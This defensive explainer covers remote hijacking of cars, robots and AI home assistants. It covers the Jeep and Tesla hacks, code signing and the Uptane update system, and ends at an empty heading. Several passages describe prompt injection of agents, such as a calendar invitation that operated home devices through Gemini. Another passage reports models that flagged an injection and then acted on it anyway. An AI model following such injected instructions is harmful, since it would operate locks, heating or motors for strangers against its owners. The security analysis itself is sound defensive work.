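# Securing AI agents that can act in the physical world against remote hijacking

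## How a machine that acts can be taken over from a distance

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools or machines. Some agents only send email or edit files. Others control actuators, which are parts such as motors, brakes, locks and heaters that turn a signal into a physical effect. In a remote hijacking, an outsider makes a machine controlled by such an agent act for them without physically tampering with it. Preventing this draws on the security of vehicles and industrial machines and on the security of language models, the AI systems that now plan what many agents do. Until recently, these two fields had little to do with each other.

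Carmakers faced remote hijacking first. In 2015, researchers gained remote access to a Jeep Cherokee's brakes, and the manufacturer had to issue a recall. Since September 2026, outside AI agents have been able to operate thermostats, lights and other devices through Google Home (Constantin, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, 2026). In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a model that turns images and language into robot movements in real-world settings. Parada calls it the company's most capable model of that kind (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

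### From input to actuator

Driver assistance can keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Software uses camera and radar signals to estimate where the lane markings and other vehicles are. A planner, the AI model that turns a request and sensor data into a sequence of actions, then picks a path and a speed. In simpler cars, hand-written rules do this instead. Many times a second, a controller calculates how much steering, throttle or braking will keep the car on that path, and sends the result as short digital messages to the small computers that run the steering motor and the brakes.

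Those messages commonly travel over the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's control computers exchange data. Every computer on the bus receives every message. Each message has a label for its content, such as wheel speed, but in the original design nothing in it proves who sent it. Omitting that proof was reasonable while the only devices on the bus were parts the manufacturer had installed. It stopped being reasonable when carmakers connected radios and phone modems to the same network, directly or through another computer. An outsider who controls any computer with access to the bus can imitate the controller, and the brake computer cannot detect the difference, even if the cameras and the planner are working perfectly. Driver assistance makes this worse in one way, because a car that steers and brakes by itself needs steering and brakes that respond to electronic messages.

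A robot run by a language model has a similar chain. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four parts. The planner receives a request such as "clean the kitchen" and data from the robot's sensors, and breaks the job into steps. A translation module converts the steps into scripts, basic motor commands or calls to the robot's software. The hardware executes them. Sensors then record the outcome and feed it back to the planner, which corrects the rest of the plan.

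A home assistant needs less between the model and the devices it controls. According to *Model Context Protocol*, a documentation page for the home automation system Home Assistant, an AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude can connect to the system, read the current state of the house and control its devices through a set of tools. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and ordinary software then switches the lamp or the heating.

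Some robots have no separate translation step. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. To make it, Google trained a language model that also handles images to generate robot actions directly. By July 2026, Google DeepMind was using AI models to control a robot's entire body, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Direct control weakens security because software can inspect a written step-by-step plan before any motor turns, whereas a stream of joint movements is much harder to judge.

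### Two kinds of takeover

Code-level takeover exploits flaws in software, passwords, keys or permissions. A program may mishandle a malformed message, every unit of a product may share one secret key, or a staff account may have access to far more than its holder needs. In each case, someone can identify the fault, fix it and release the fix.

In a prompt-level takeover, an AI model follows instructions in an outsider's words or images while the software runs exactly as its makers built it. Suppose an owner asks an assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one message, from a stranger, contains a request to turn up the heating. If the model acts on it, the assistant uses a valid login and a tool that the owner approved. Researchers showed in 2025 that they could use a calendar invitation to operate devices in a home this way, through Google's Gemini assistant.

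A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the text of a fetched email or web page as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, traces many of the security flaws in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Telephone networks once had the same problem. Voice and switching commands shared a line, so callers could whistle control tones into the handset, until the phone companies moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) uses that history to explain prompt injection, the insertion of an outsider's instructions into a model's input.

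In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be completely cured the way SQL injection was. Attackers used to type fragments of SQL, the language websites use to query their databases, into ordinary form fields, and the databases ran them. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it. David C argues that a language model allows no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whatever its source. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider induces to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language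 model "inherently confusable".

Developers tag each part of the input as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to rank these sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well the model's internal activity preserves these distinctions. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify the tag from that activity, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. When applied to injected text, the classifiers identified the role that the text imitated, not the one on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A correlation of that size is good evidence that the labels fail inside the model. It would also explain why, in earlier work that the paper cites,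 models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks still failed against human testers and adaptive attacks nearly every time. On this account, training has taught those models to recognise familiar attacks, and new phrasings get past them.

Prompt-level takeover is also less predictable than an exploited software flaw. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested 2,000 injected texts on each of two models with downloadable weights. One model followed the outsider's instruction 800 times and the other 569 times. Because they had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, these figures do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. They do show that one failed attack is little evidence that the next will fail. Detecting an injection also does not guarantee that the model will resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues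 on a small model. In 47% of the 634 turns where a detector had correctly flagged an injection, the model acknowledged the risk in its output and then took a non-defensive action anyway.

Some researchers are still trying to create a real separation between instructions and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several lines of research, including blocks of input that a model can read but never execute and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. It acknowledges that today's delimiters and role labels create no hard boundary. For now, it is prudent to design machines with actuators as NIST recommends for language-model systems in general, on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output. This makes it important to have an action gate between the planner and the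 motor. The gate is a separate check that can refuse an action whether or not anyone notices the injection.

### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, as the programmer Willison (2024) points out, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model, who finds an input that gets it to do what its maker trained it to refuse. This usually harms someone else or breaks the maker's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in content that the model reads for its task, such as an email, a web page or a sign. NIST points out that this often harms the user.

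An owner who jailbreaks a robot in the same room has misused it, but no outsider has hijacked it. Better refusal training may help against that owner, but it does little to protect a householder whose assistant reads a hostile message. The message can ask for something normal, such as turning on a boiler, which is a problem only because of where the request came from.

The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection is somewhat blurred for robots. A delivery robot that takes spoken requests from passers-by briefly treats each of them as a user, so a stranger who talks it into something dangerous doesn't fit neatly into either category. Researchers also use the terms loosely, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injection. Jailbreaking a robot is harder in one way than jailbreaking a chatbot. As Huang and colleagues explain, the model must produce commands that the robot's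 software accepts and its body can perform, and many tricks that work on chatbots produce plans that call nonexistent functions.

### Where trust changes hands

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In a car, one lies between the radio, which accepts signals from outside, and the CAN bus. In a house with an AI agent, one lies between the incoming mail and the model, and another between the model and the front-door lock. Because a language model cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's text from its owner's instructions, most of the protection has to come from the boundary between the model and the lock.

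Some home systems already limit what an AI agent can do. Home Assistant gives an AI app only the tools that the owner allows, and reserves some sets of tools for administrators. Google Home blocks outside agents from unlocking doors, as Constantin reports, though Google warns in its documentation that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that is processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges, so an assistant that had just opened a stranger's email would lose its access to the heating. The rule is sound, but it would also disable much of what people buy such assistants to do.

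A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can feed something into it. For a car, these include the phone connection, Bluetooth, the maker's servers and the software update channel. Engineers can list these points and close or guard each one. They can't make such a list for an agent that reads and looks around, since any document or visible object might carry an instruction. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the environment becomes the attack surface for robots, and that an attack that manipulates physical objects can work across different models and keep working after software updates.

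### What changes when the output is physical

A collision can't be undone, whereas a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer and an administrator can restore deleted files from a backup. This is the plainest reason to treat physical machines differently from software, and Ma and colleagues build on it. They argue that even a correct plan may be dangerous, because language leaves out force, friction and timing, and the same command can have very different results in different physical states.

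Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The safety of "stop" also depends on the situation. Someone can safely disconnect an office computer and sort out the damage later, but a car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and a two-legged robot that loses power on a staircase falls down it. A protective system therefore needs information about the situation before it can choose a safe response. Ma and colleagues go further, arguing that checking an action once, before execution, is fundamentally insufficient. This is a strong objection to a fixed list of forbidden commands, but a weaker one to a gate that keeps reading the sensors while the machine moves.

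Identical machines share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on the whole fleet. Google advertises its home platform to developers as a network of more than 750 million devices. These come from many makers and run different software, so a flaw in one lamp would not affect them all, but a flaw in the service that commands them could affect far more. Defenders may also be able to repair a whole fleet in days with an over-the-air update, which is new software sent over a wireless network, provided that outsiders cannot use the same channel.

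### Four questions for every case

Cars, robots and home assistants differ too much to compare part by part, but the same four questions apply to all of them. The first is how the outsider got in, which separates code-level from prompt-level takeover and identifies the input that nobody had guarded. The second is what let the outsider reach the actuators. A hijacked radio that can only play music is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous when a further boundary between it and the actuators is missing or too weak.

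A maker may be able to fix a flaw in an afternoon by correcting its own server, or it may have to send an over-the-air update or ask owners to come to a workshop, and many machines stay vulnerable in the meantime. Checking who issued a software update protects a robot as well as it protects a car, but it doesn't stop a malicious instruction in an email that the robot's planner reads, because the planner may follow the instruction even when all its software is correctly signed.

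## The Jeep Cherokee, 2015: from the radio to the brakes, and a recall

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected to the CAN bus, the internal network of a production car, and sent forged messages that could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that anyone who can plug a computer into a car can also cut its brake lines. In 2011, the same group called this objection justified in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues) and tested whether an outsider could do as much without touching the car.

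The researchers got in through several routes, including mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the car's built-in phone. In one trial, they took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and used a single command to make both sound a harmless chime. Almost all the flaws were where one company's software connected to another's. Carmakers bought software as they bought mechanical parts, by giving a supplier a specification and fitting the finished component, and they often had no access to the source code. Suppliers could test their own parts, but weaknesses that appeared only when parts were combined were hard for anyone to find.

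The 2011 study did not name the car or explain the attacks in detail, and the argument about physical access continued. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, next took control of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a cable. Toyota replied that it was concerned with wireless attacks from outside the vehicle, and that its systems were "robust and secure". Miller told Scientific American, in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, that he and Valasek then tried a remote attack because manufacturers had dismissed the wired ones.

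To choose a target, they compared the designs of many models by how many entry points each car had, how easily a message could travel from there to the safety-critical computers, and what those computers could physically do. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three that looked most promising on all counts, and it was within their budget.

### From the phone network to the brakes

The Jeep's touchscreen radio, a Uconnect unit made by Harman, had a mobile data connection through the carrier Sprint. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains that a service through which programs inside the radio exchanged requests also accepted requests from outside, without a password. Fiat Chrysler's American arm, FCA US (2015), told the regulator that the service's port had been left open unintentionally and that the radio's firewall let outside devices through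 by default. Sprint also did not block connections between its customers' devices. Valasek could connect from Pittsburgh to a Jeep in St. Louis, and any device on Sprint's network could have done the same from anywhere in the country.

At this point an intruder could track the car, change the fan speed and the volume, and put a picture on the screen, but could not yet control the brakes. The Jeep had two CAN buses, one mainly for driving functions such as the engine, brakes and steering, and the other mainly for comfort features such as heated seats. The radio was connected to both, but its main processor could not send arbitrary messages on either. A second chip inside the radio handled that traffic.

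That chip was the last boundary between the phone network and the brakes, and it failed because it accepted altered firmware, the software built into a component. With code signing, which uses a cryptographic mark to check who issued a piece of software and whether it has been changed, the chip could have rejected the firmware. Four years earlier, Checkoway and colleagues had advised that a control computer attached to several buses should accept new firmware only from the bus least exposed to outsiders. In the Jeep, the altered firmware came from the processor connected to the phone network.

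Once the researchers controlled the second chip, they could send messages to every computer on both buses, and those computers had no way to tell who was sending. During a test drive for the magazine *Wired*, they disabled the transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public notice about the flaw, reports that at lower speeds they could also kill the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

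Those speed limits existed partly because some of the car's protections worked. When the Jeep's brake computer received forged collision-prevention requests alongside genuine messages that contradicted them, it switched collision prevention off. The parking system also shut down when messages conflicted. Valasek and Miller found a way round this, but it relied on diagnostic functions available only at low speed. They say they put little effort into this part of the work because their subject was remote entry, so the limits they ran into are a poor guide to what a more patient attacker could have achieved.

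### What parking assistance added

In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues wrote that computers controlled almost everything in a modern car, and that steering and the parking brake were the last exceptions. On the 2014 Jeep, each had a computer on the same bus as the radio.

Driver-assistance features such as automatic parking and lane keeping required the steering computer to accept commands over the CAN bus, which Valasek and Miller had first exploited on the older cars. The Jeep also had adaptive cruise control, which could brake the car to a complete stop, and a collision system that braked if the driver wasn't paying attention.

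They believe that these features make driving safer, and nothing in their work contradicts that. But even with no flaw of its own, parking assistance increased the harm that a flaw elsewhere in the car could cause. Before it was added, someone who broke into the radio could not have turned the wheel. An engineer who reviewed parking assistance separately could have approved it with good reason, since it did what the driver asked and shut down when its messages conflicted. The danger existed even if a driver never used automatic parking, because the steering motor could still take electronic commands.

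### Eighteen months from discovery to block

FCA US knew about the weakness before Miller and Valasek reported it. In January 2014, a firm it had hired for a penetration test, a simulated attack to find security flaws, identified the open port. Harman immediately began working on improvements, and the first went into newly built cars in July 2014. Cars already on the road did not get any improvements until July 2015.

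Miller and Valasek disclosed their findings to the company privately, starting with the exposed service in October 2014. In March 2015 they told the company about the second chip and announced that they would present the work at two security conferences in August. In May they told the company that the service was reachable over the phone network as well as the car's Wi-Fi. On July 16, FCA US released a free software update, which owners could download or have a dealer install. *Wired* published its article on July 21.

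The next repair, a block on traffic to the open port in Sprint's network, needed no action from owners. Sprint tested it in one market on July 22 and extended it to the whole country the next day. FCA US said this removed the known risk of long-range hacking. According to Valasek and Miller, an attacker then had to be close to an unpatched car. The block took two days to test and deploy, but it came two to three months after the researchers had reported the phone-network route. Publicity and the approaching conferences probably influenced the timing more than any technical difficulty did. In *Unhacking the hack* (2015), a public statement of July 24, FCA US stresses that it had begun distributing the update before anyone demonstrated an attack. The update did precede the public demonstration, but the company had known for months that one was coming.

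The July 16 update was a voluntary service measure. On July 21, regulators asked FCA US to turn it into a recall, which is a formal campaign, overseen by a regulator, to repair a safety defect in products already sold. In the United States, the manufacturer files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notifies the owners, repairs the vehicles free of charge and reports every quarter how many it has dealt with. FCA US agreed on July 23 to recall about 1.4 million vehicles, under the number 15V-461. The company had at first said, shortly after the article, that it would contact the owners of only 471,000, as Krisher (2015) reported in *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*.

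FCA US never conceded that the vulnerability was a defect under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act. Its committee on vehicle regulations decided that it was not, and agreed to a recall out of caution. The company was in a weak position to resist, since it already faced penalties from NHTSA over its handling of 23 earlier recalls. A few days later the agency set those penalties at a record $105 million. The recall therefore did not settle whether a security flaw that nobody has exploited legally counts as a safety defect. In practice NHTSA treated the question as settled, and called the recall "an important precedent" for how it and the industry would respond to such flaws.

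Owners received the new software on a USB stick in the mail and could install it themselves or go to a dealer. An over-the-air update, which Tesla was already using for its cars, would have required neither a stick nor a dealer visit. ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial systems, warned owners against inserting media of unknown origin into their vehicles. That advice was hard to apply to the mailed sticks.

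The company had also missed 7,810 Jeep Renegades. In the chronology for a second recall, 15V-508, FCA US (2015) says it confirmed only on August 3 that they had the same fault. Sprint's block already covered these cars, although FCA US hadn't known they needed it. A network block affects everything that uses the network, whereas a recall reaches only the vehicles on the manufacturer's list. But NHTSA warned, as Automotive Fleet reported, that the block might not cover every vehicle and did nothing about other ways to break in.

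### How many cars received the update

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists how many vehicles the manufacturer, FCA US, counted as remedied at seven dates. In October 2015, two months after the first notices went out, the count was 537,305 of 1,416,376, or 38%. By July 2016 it was 80%, which left more than 280,000 vehicles without the remedy. The share jumped to 96% in the following quarter, though the table gives no reason, and reached 98.6% in July 2017.

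That is a very high final figure, though "remedied" also covers vehicles that needed no repair when inspected and vehicles returned to inventory. For security, the speed of the repairs matters more than the final figure, because an attacker can use a published flaw on every unrepaired car at once. A worn part fails in a few cars at a time, so a repair that takes a year still prevents most of the accidents. Valasek and Miller published their flaw in August 2015, and for the next year hundreds of thousands of owners depended largely on Sprint's block.

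NHTSA's guidance on vehicle cybersecurity (2022) cites the Sprint block when it recommends that manufacturers prepare ways to change network routing rules quickly for one vehicle, some vehicles or all of them. It also recommends keeping a record of the software components in every vehicle, so that a manufacturer can tell at once which vehicles a new flaw affects. Such a record might have helped the manufacturer find the Renegades sooner.

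### Thirty complaints and no confirmed attack

On July 24, 2015, NHTSA opened an inquiry, RQ15-004, into whether the repair worked and whether other vehicles had the same weakness. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004* reproduces its findings. Investigators identified 30 complaints or field reports from owners who thought hacking had or might have caused a theft or a malfunction. Owners filed 26 of these after the *Wired* article. Most concerned the radio, the navigation or the air conditioning. Three described engine stalls and one described sudden acceleration, but none involved the steering and braking effects the researchers had shown. NHTSA confirmed no case of hacking and closed the inquiry in January 2016.

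Four owners sued FCA US and Harman, arguing that they would have paid less for their vehicles had they known of the flaw. In July 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. According to Justia's summary, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), nobody had successfully hacked any vehicle other than the *Wired* Jeep, and the owners had produced no evidence that they had overpaid. The owners cited expert reports on appeal, but the judges held that this came "far too late", according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022). The court decided the case on proof of financial loss and did not find that the flaw was harmless. The ruling suggests that American owners are unlikely to be compensated for a vulnerability that a manufacturer repairs before anyone exploits it.

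The alarm may have been out of proportion. FCA US pointed out that two experts had needed months to take over one car, and ICS-CERT agreed that a working attack was difficult to build. Checkoway and colleagues had conceded in 2011 that mass sabotage of cars was highly speculative. They thought theft and eavesdropping were more likely motives, though there are easier ways to steal a Jeep than rewriting its radio's firmware.

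The difficulty of the first attack says little about the second, however. Once someone has written the software, other people can run it without the same skill, and in this case they could have done so from anywhere in the country. Valasek and Miller tried to estimate how many vehicles were exposed with a method biologists use to count wild animals. In one scan of the network they came across 2,695 vehicles, and only 21 of the sightings were repeats. If there had been just a few thousand such vehicles, they would have kept meeting the same ones. The formula they used divides the square of the number found by slightly less than the number of repeats:

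2,694² ÷ 19 ≈ 382,000, give or take about 89,000.

Miller and Valasek's scan did not fully meet the assumptions of the method they used to estimate the number of vulnerable vehicles, and the recall of 1.4 million vehicles suggests that their estimate was far too low. They also warned that the attack needed no action by the driver, so a program could in principle have spread from car to car by itself.

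The lack of recorded attacks doesn't show what criminals would have done with an open route and a published method, because few people knew about the flaw before July 2015 and the long-range route was closed two days after the article. It is also unclear whether anyone would have noticed an attack, since without detailed logs an engine stalled by a hacker looks the same as one stalled by a faulty sensor. In a September 2015 letter to FCA US, NHTSA (2015) asked what ability the company's vehicles had to detect attacks and record evidence of them. It also asked for any threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which carmakers list possible attacks and rate their harm and feasibility. NHTSA could fine the company up to $7,000 a day for failing to answer. Seven years later, NHTSA was still asking manufacturers, in its guidance, to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct an attack.

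On balance, the recall was justified. Any one driver was very unlikely to be harmed, but a single flaw exposed more than a million vehicles to the same attacker, and a free software update fixed it.

### Separating the radio from the brakes

NHTSA also investigated similar radios that Harman sold to Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen, and found no reason to suspect the same vulnerability. *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the agency credited several layers of security and "partitioned communication domains", and noted that these radios interacted differently with the rest of the car. *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking* adds that Audi put its wireless services on a separate hardware module, with a gateway between parts of the car's network. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison that the case offers, but the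 radios' hardware and software also differed, so it does not isolate the effect of the gateway. NHTSA also based its conclusion on technical information supplied during the investigation, which is weaker evidence than a failed attack by skilled people would be.

The recall update, delivered on a USB stick, closed the listening services and tightened the firewall, but software could not change the Jeep's wiring to add an equivalent gateway. The radio stayed attached to both buses, so another flaw in its wireless connections could have given an intruder the same access. At the time, the CERT Coordination Center called updates "a necessary but insufficient defensive activity" and urged manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from the ones that communicate with the outside.

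Complete isolation is rarely possible. Checkoway and colleagues rejected it as a simple cure because useful features depend on the connections. A radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs speed data, but it doesn't need to send anything to the brakes. A gateway can let the speed data through and block messages from the radio to the brakes. NHTSA recommends gateways that pass only messages on an approved list. If such a gateway had separated the Jeep's radio from its driving functions, an intruder who controlled both chips in the radio would have had to find a second flaw, in the gateway, before forging a brake command.

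Much like the Jeep's radio, an AI agent's planner takes in material from strangers and is connected to actuators. It is harder to protect in one respect, because no driver needed the port that Sprint blocked, but people give an assistant access to their email so that it will read what arrives. The separation therefore has to be inside the agent. For example, one model could read the messages while a different component, which never sees them, controls the lock and the heating.

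An approved list is also less useful against a hijacked planner than against a hijacked radio. A radio never needs to send a brake command, so a gateway can refuse every one. A household agent may have good reasons to send "unlock the front door" several times a week, and a hijacker's command would be identical. Another of NHTSA's recommendations is more helpful here because it sets limits that apply no matter who sends the command. It suggests allowing a diagnostic function that disables individual brakes for repair work only at low speed, never on all the brakes at once, and only for a limited time. Similar restrictions kept some of the Jeep attacks to low speeds even after every boundary in front of the brakes had failed. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be a cap on force and speed in the motor controller, where the planner cannot change it.

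The tools that owners and developers add to an agent are comparable to the Jeep's parking assistance. Each new tool extends the physical reach of anyone who takes over the planner, even if the tool has no flaws and the owner hardly uses it. A review should therefore cover what an intruder could do with the new tool and all the existing ones together. For example, a door lock that only its owner can operate by phone poses a modest risk, which grows if the lock is controlled by an agent that also reads messages from strangers and has the family's holiday dates in its calendar.

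## Tesla, 2016, and the Uptane design: who may change a machine's software

A gateway between a car's radio and its brakes protects the brakes only if outsiders cannot replace the gateway's software. In 2016, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, got past such a gateway in the Tesla Model S by overwriting its firmware. Tesla responded by restricting who could issue software for the car.

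### The Model S and the ten-day repair

According to Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016), the team could remotely control an unmodified Model S with the latest firmware, whether it was parked or moving. Fortune (2016) describes a video in which the team brakes a moving car, starts its wipers and opens its trunk. The Next Web (2016) reports that they applied the brakes from 12 miles away.

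The researchers got in through the web browser on the dashboard screen. As Andy Greenberg explained in *Wired* (2016), they set up a Wi-Fi hotspot that sent the browser to their own page, then used a flaw in the car's Linux operating system to take over the dashboard computer. They still could not operate the brakes, because the gateway passed only certain commands from that computer to the driving components. But the gateway accepted new firmware without checking who had issued it. After installing their own firmware, they could send any message over the CAN bus.

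Tesla and the researchers disagreed about how much the driver had to do. Tesla said someone had to join the hotspot by hand and open the malicious page, while the researchers said the car could connect by itself. Nie, Liu and Du (2017), in *Free-Fall*, add that an attacker might lure a driver to such a page over the phone network. The driver's role affected how likely any one driver was to be attacked, but the gateway would have accepted the firmware either way.

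Within ten days of receiving the report, Tesla sent a fix over the air to all Model S and Model X cars. It patched the browser and the operating system, but JB Straubel, the company's chief technical officer, thought the ability to rewrite the driving components' firmware was the more serious problem, so the update also added code signing. Tesla had already been working on code signing for months and brought the release forward, so another carmaker might need much longer than ten days to design a similar repair. Tesla could also deliver its repair quickly because it updated cars over the air, whereas a year earlier FCA US had been mailing USB sticks to its customers.

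In the system that Nie and colleagues describe, the dashboard computer gives the gateway a small updater program and a package of firmware for the car's other computers. The gateway checks the updater's signature before running it, and the updater checks the signature on each piece of firmware before installing it. Tesla put these checks on the gateway because the computers in individual components are too small to verify signatures easily. Those computers still accept whatever the updater sends them, so their security depends heavily on the gateway's.

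In 2017 Keen Security Lab bypassed Tesla's code signing and again controlled several of the car's computers at once (*New Car Hacking Research*, 2017). Tesla sent out patches in July, and most of its active cars had them by the end of the month. A signature check is software and can have flaws, so a maker that relies on one also needs a quick way to repair it.

Charlie Miller told Greenberg that code signing might not have stopped the Jeep attack, but would have made it so much harder that he and Valasek probably wouldn't have tried. Josh Corman of the security group I Am the Cavalry said major carmakers had resisted code signing, partly because it would affect their suppliers, dealers, mechanics and makers of aftermarket tools. Tesla controlled more of its supply chain and had fewer of these people to consult. The carmakers' objection is partly valid, since a manufacturer that holds the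 only signing key can also lock out independent garages.

### Two million alarms that owners must update themselves

A dealer may fit a car with a computer that the carmaker cannot update. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six devices that let a driver operate a car from a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Three had robust security, but the others had critical flaws. The most widespread of the flawed devices was an alarm sold as KARR, which dealers in Southern California had been installing since 2017 to manage their stock and prevent theft.

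Every KARR device used the same secret key, so working it out for one car gave the researchers access to all of them. An attacker within about five yards could unlock the doors or prevent a parked car from starting. The researchers identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles, and UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026) later put the number at 2.2 million or more. The device stays active even if the buyer declines to pay for it. Aaron Schulman, who led the research, said in KPBS's *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system* (2026) that about half the people who have one don't know it.

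Yu and colleagues told the vendor about the flaw in January 2025. The vendor took some initial steps soon afterwards but did not release a firmware update until July 20, 2026. Owners have to install the update themselves through an app, which those who have never heard of the alarm are unlikely to do. Removing the alarm means opening the dashboard and cutting wires that run into the ignition system.

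The KARR flaw is less dangerous than the Tesla one, because the attacker has to stand near the car and cannot brake or steer it. But it may last much longer, because its repair depends on 2.2 million separate decisions. Tesla could repair its cars without asking anyone to do anything, through the same internet connection that had let researchers in. The KARR researchers suggest that such devices should require someone to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect. That would stop a stranger in the street even if the stranger knew the key.

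### How Uptane divides the authority to sign

Code signing also creates a key that attackers can steal. If a carmaker signs all its software with one key and keeps that key on its update server, anyone who breaks into the server can issue software to the whole fleet. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Uptane*, list Adobe, Microsoft and WordPress among the organisations whose software repositories had been compromised. They assumed this would happen again and designed Uptane, an update system for cars, to limit what an intruder could do afterwards.

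Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and Southwest Research Institute developed Uptane with the car industry, adapting The Update Framework, an existing system for protecting software repositories. NYU's *Uptane Releases V.1.1.0 of its Standard; Introduces Deployment Best Practices* (2021) dates the first version of the standard to July 2019 and reports that Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system for cars, had incorporated the design. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues applied formal verification, a mathematical way of checking a design, to Uptane's security properties. They write that many people consider Uptane the next de facto standard for over-the-air car updates.

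A carmaker using Uptane runs two repositories. The Image repository holds the software and signed descriptions of every file. People manage it, add to it perhaps once or twice a month, and keep its most important keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The Director repository selects which of those files a particular car should install. It must handle requests from thousands of differently equipped cars at any hour, so it runs automatically and its keys are always online. An intruder is more likely to reach those online keys, so Uptane gives them less power. Someone who has them can select software, but a computer that performs all of Uptane's checks will install a file only if it also matches a signed description from the Image repository.

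Each repository divides its signing among four roles, as the Uptane standard sets out:

- **Root** signs the list of keys that the car should trust for every role, and can revoke a stolen key.
- **Targets** signs a description of each file, including its size and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of the current Targets files and their version numbers, which fixes what belongs to one release.
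- **Timestamp** signs a short notice of the latest Snapshot, so that a car can tell whether there is anything new.

An update begins when the car's main update computer, the Primary, collects a signed statement from each of the other computers about the software it is running and sends the list to the Director. The Director compares the list with its inventory of that car, works out which new versions are compatible with each other, and signs an instruction naming the file each computer should install.

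The Primary then gets the correct time from a secure source and checks the Director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets statements in that order. It checks the Image repository's statements in the same order, then confirms that the name, length and hash of each file match in both repositories. The Primary downloads the software only after these checks pass, then calculates its hash and passes the software to the computer that needs it. That computer repeats as many of the checks as it can, installs the file when conditions are safe, such as when the car is parked, and reports back.

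These checks protect the car however the software reaches it. A car with Uptane could safely accept an update from a USB stick that arrived in the mail, because a forged file would fail the comparison.

### Forged, old, withheld and mismatched software

Besides forging software, an attacker can do harm by installing an old version that the maker signed. Last year's brake firmware, for example, still has a valid signature but may have a well-known flaw. An Uptane computer stores the version numbers it has accepted and rejects lower ones. The carmaker can also give each piece of software a release counter, which protects against old versions even if an intruder controls the Director.

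Withholding an update is harder to prevent. An attacker who controls the connection can replay old signed statements so that the car appears to be up to date. Uptane puts an expiry date on every statement, and the Uptane deployment guide suggests about a day for those the Director signs online. Once a statement expires, the car rejects it and can report a possible attack. But the car still doesn't have the new software, and an attacker can keep it that way by blocking all traffic. Checking expiry dates also depends on the car's clock. The guide advises against setting that clock by GPS, because attackers can imitate civilian GPS signals.

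Mismatched software can disable a car even if every piece is genuine. A new brake program may require messages in a format that the old steering program doesn't send. The Snapshot list makes it harder for an attacker to combine files from different releases, and the Director checks compatibility before it signs anything. The carmaker would also be able to see from the car's reports if an installation was incomplete.

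### What one stolen key allows

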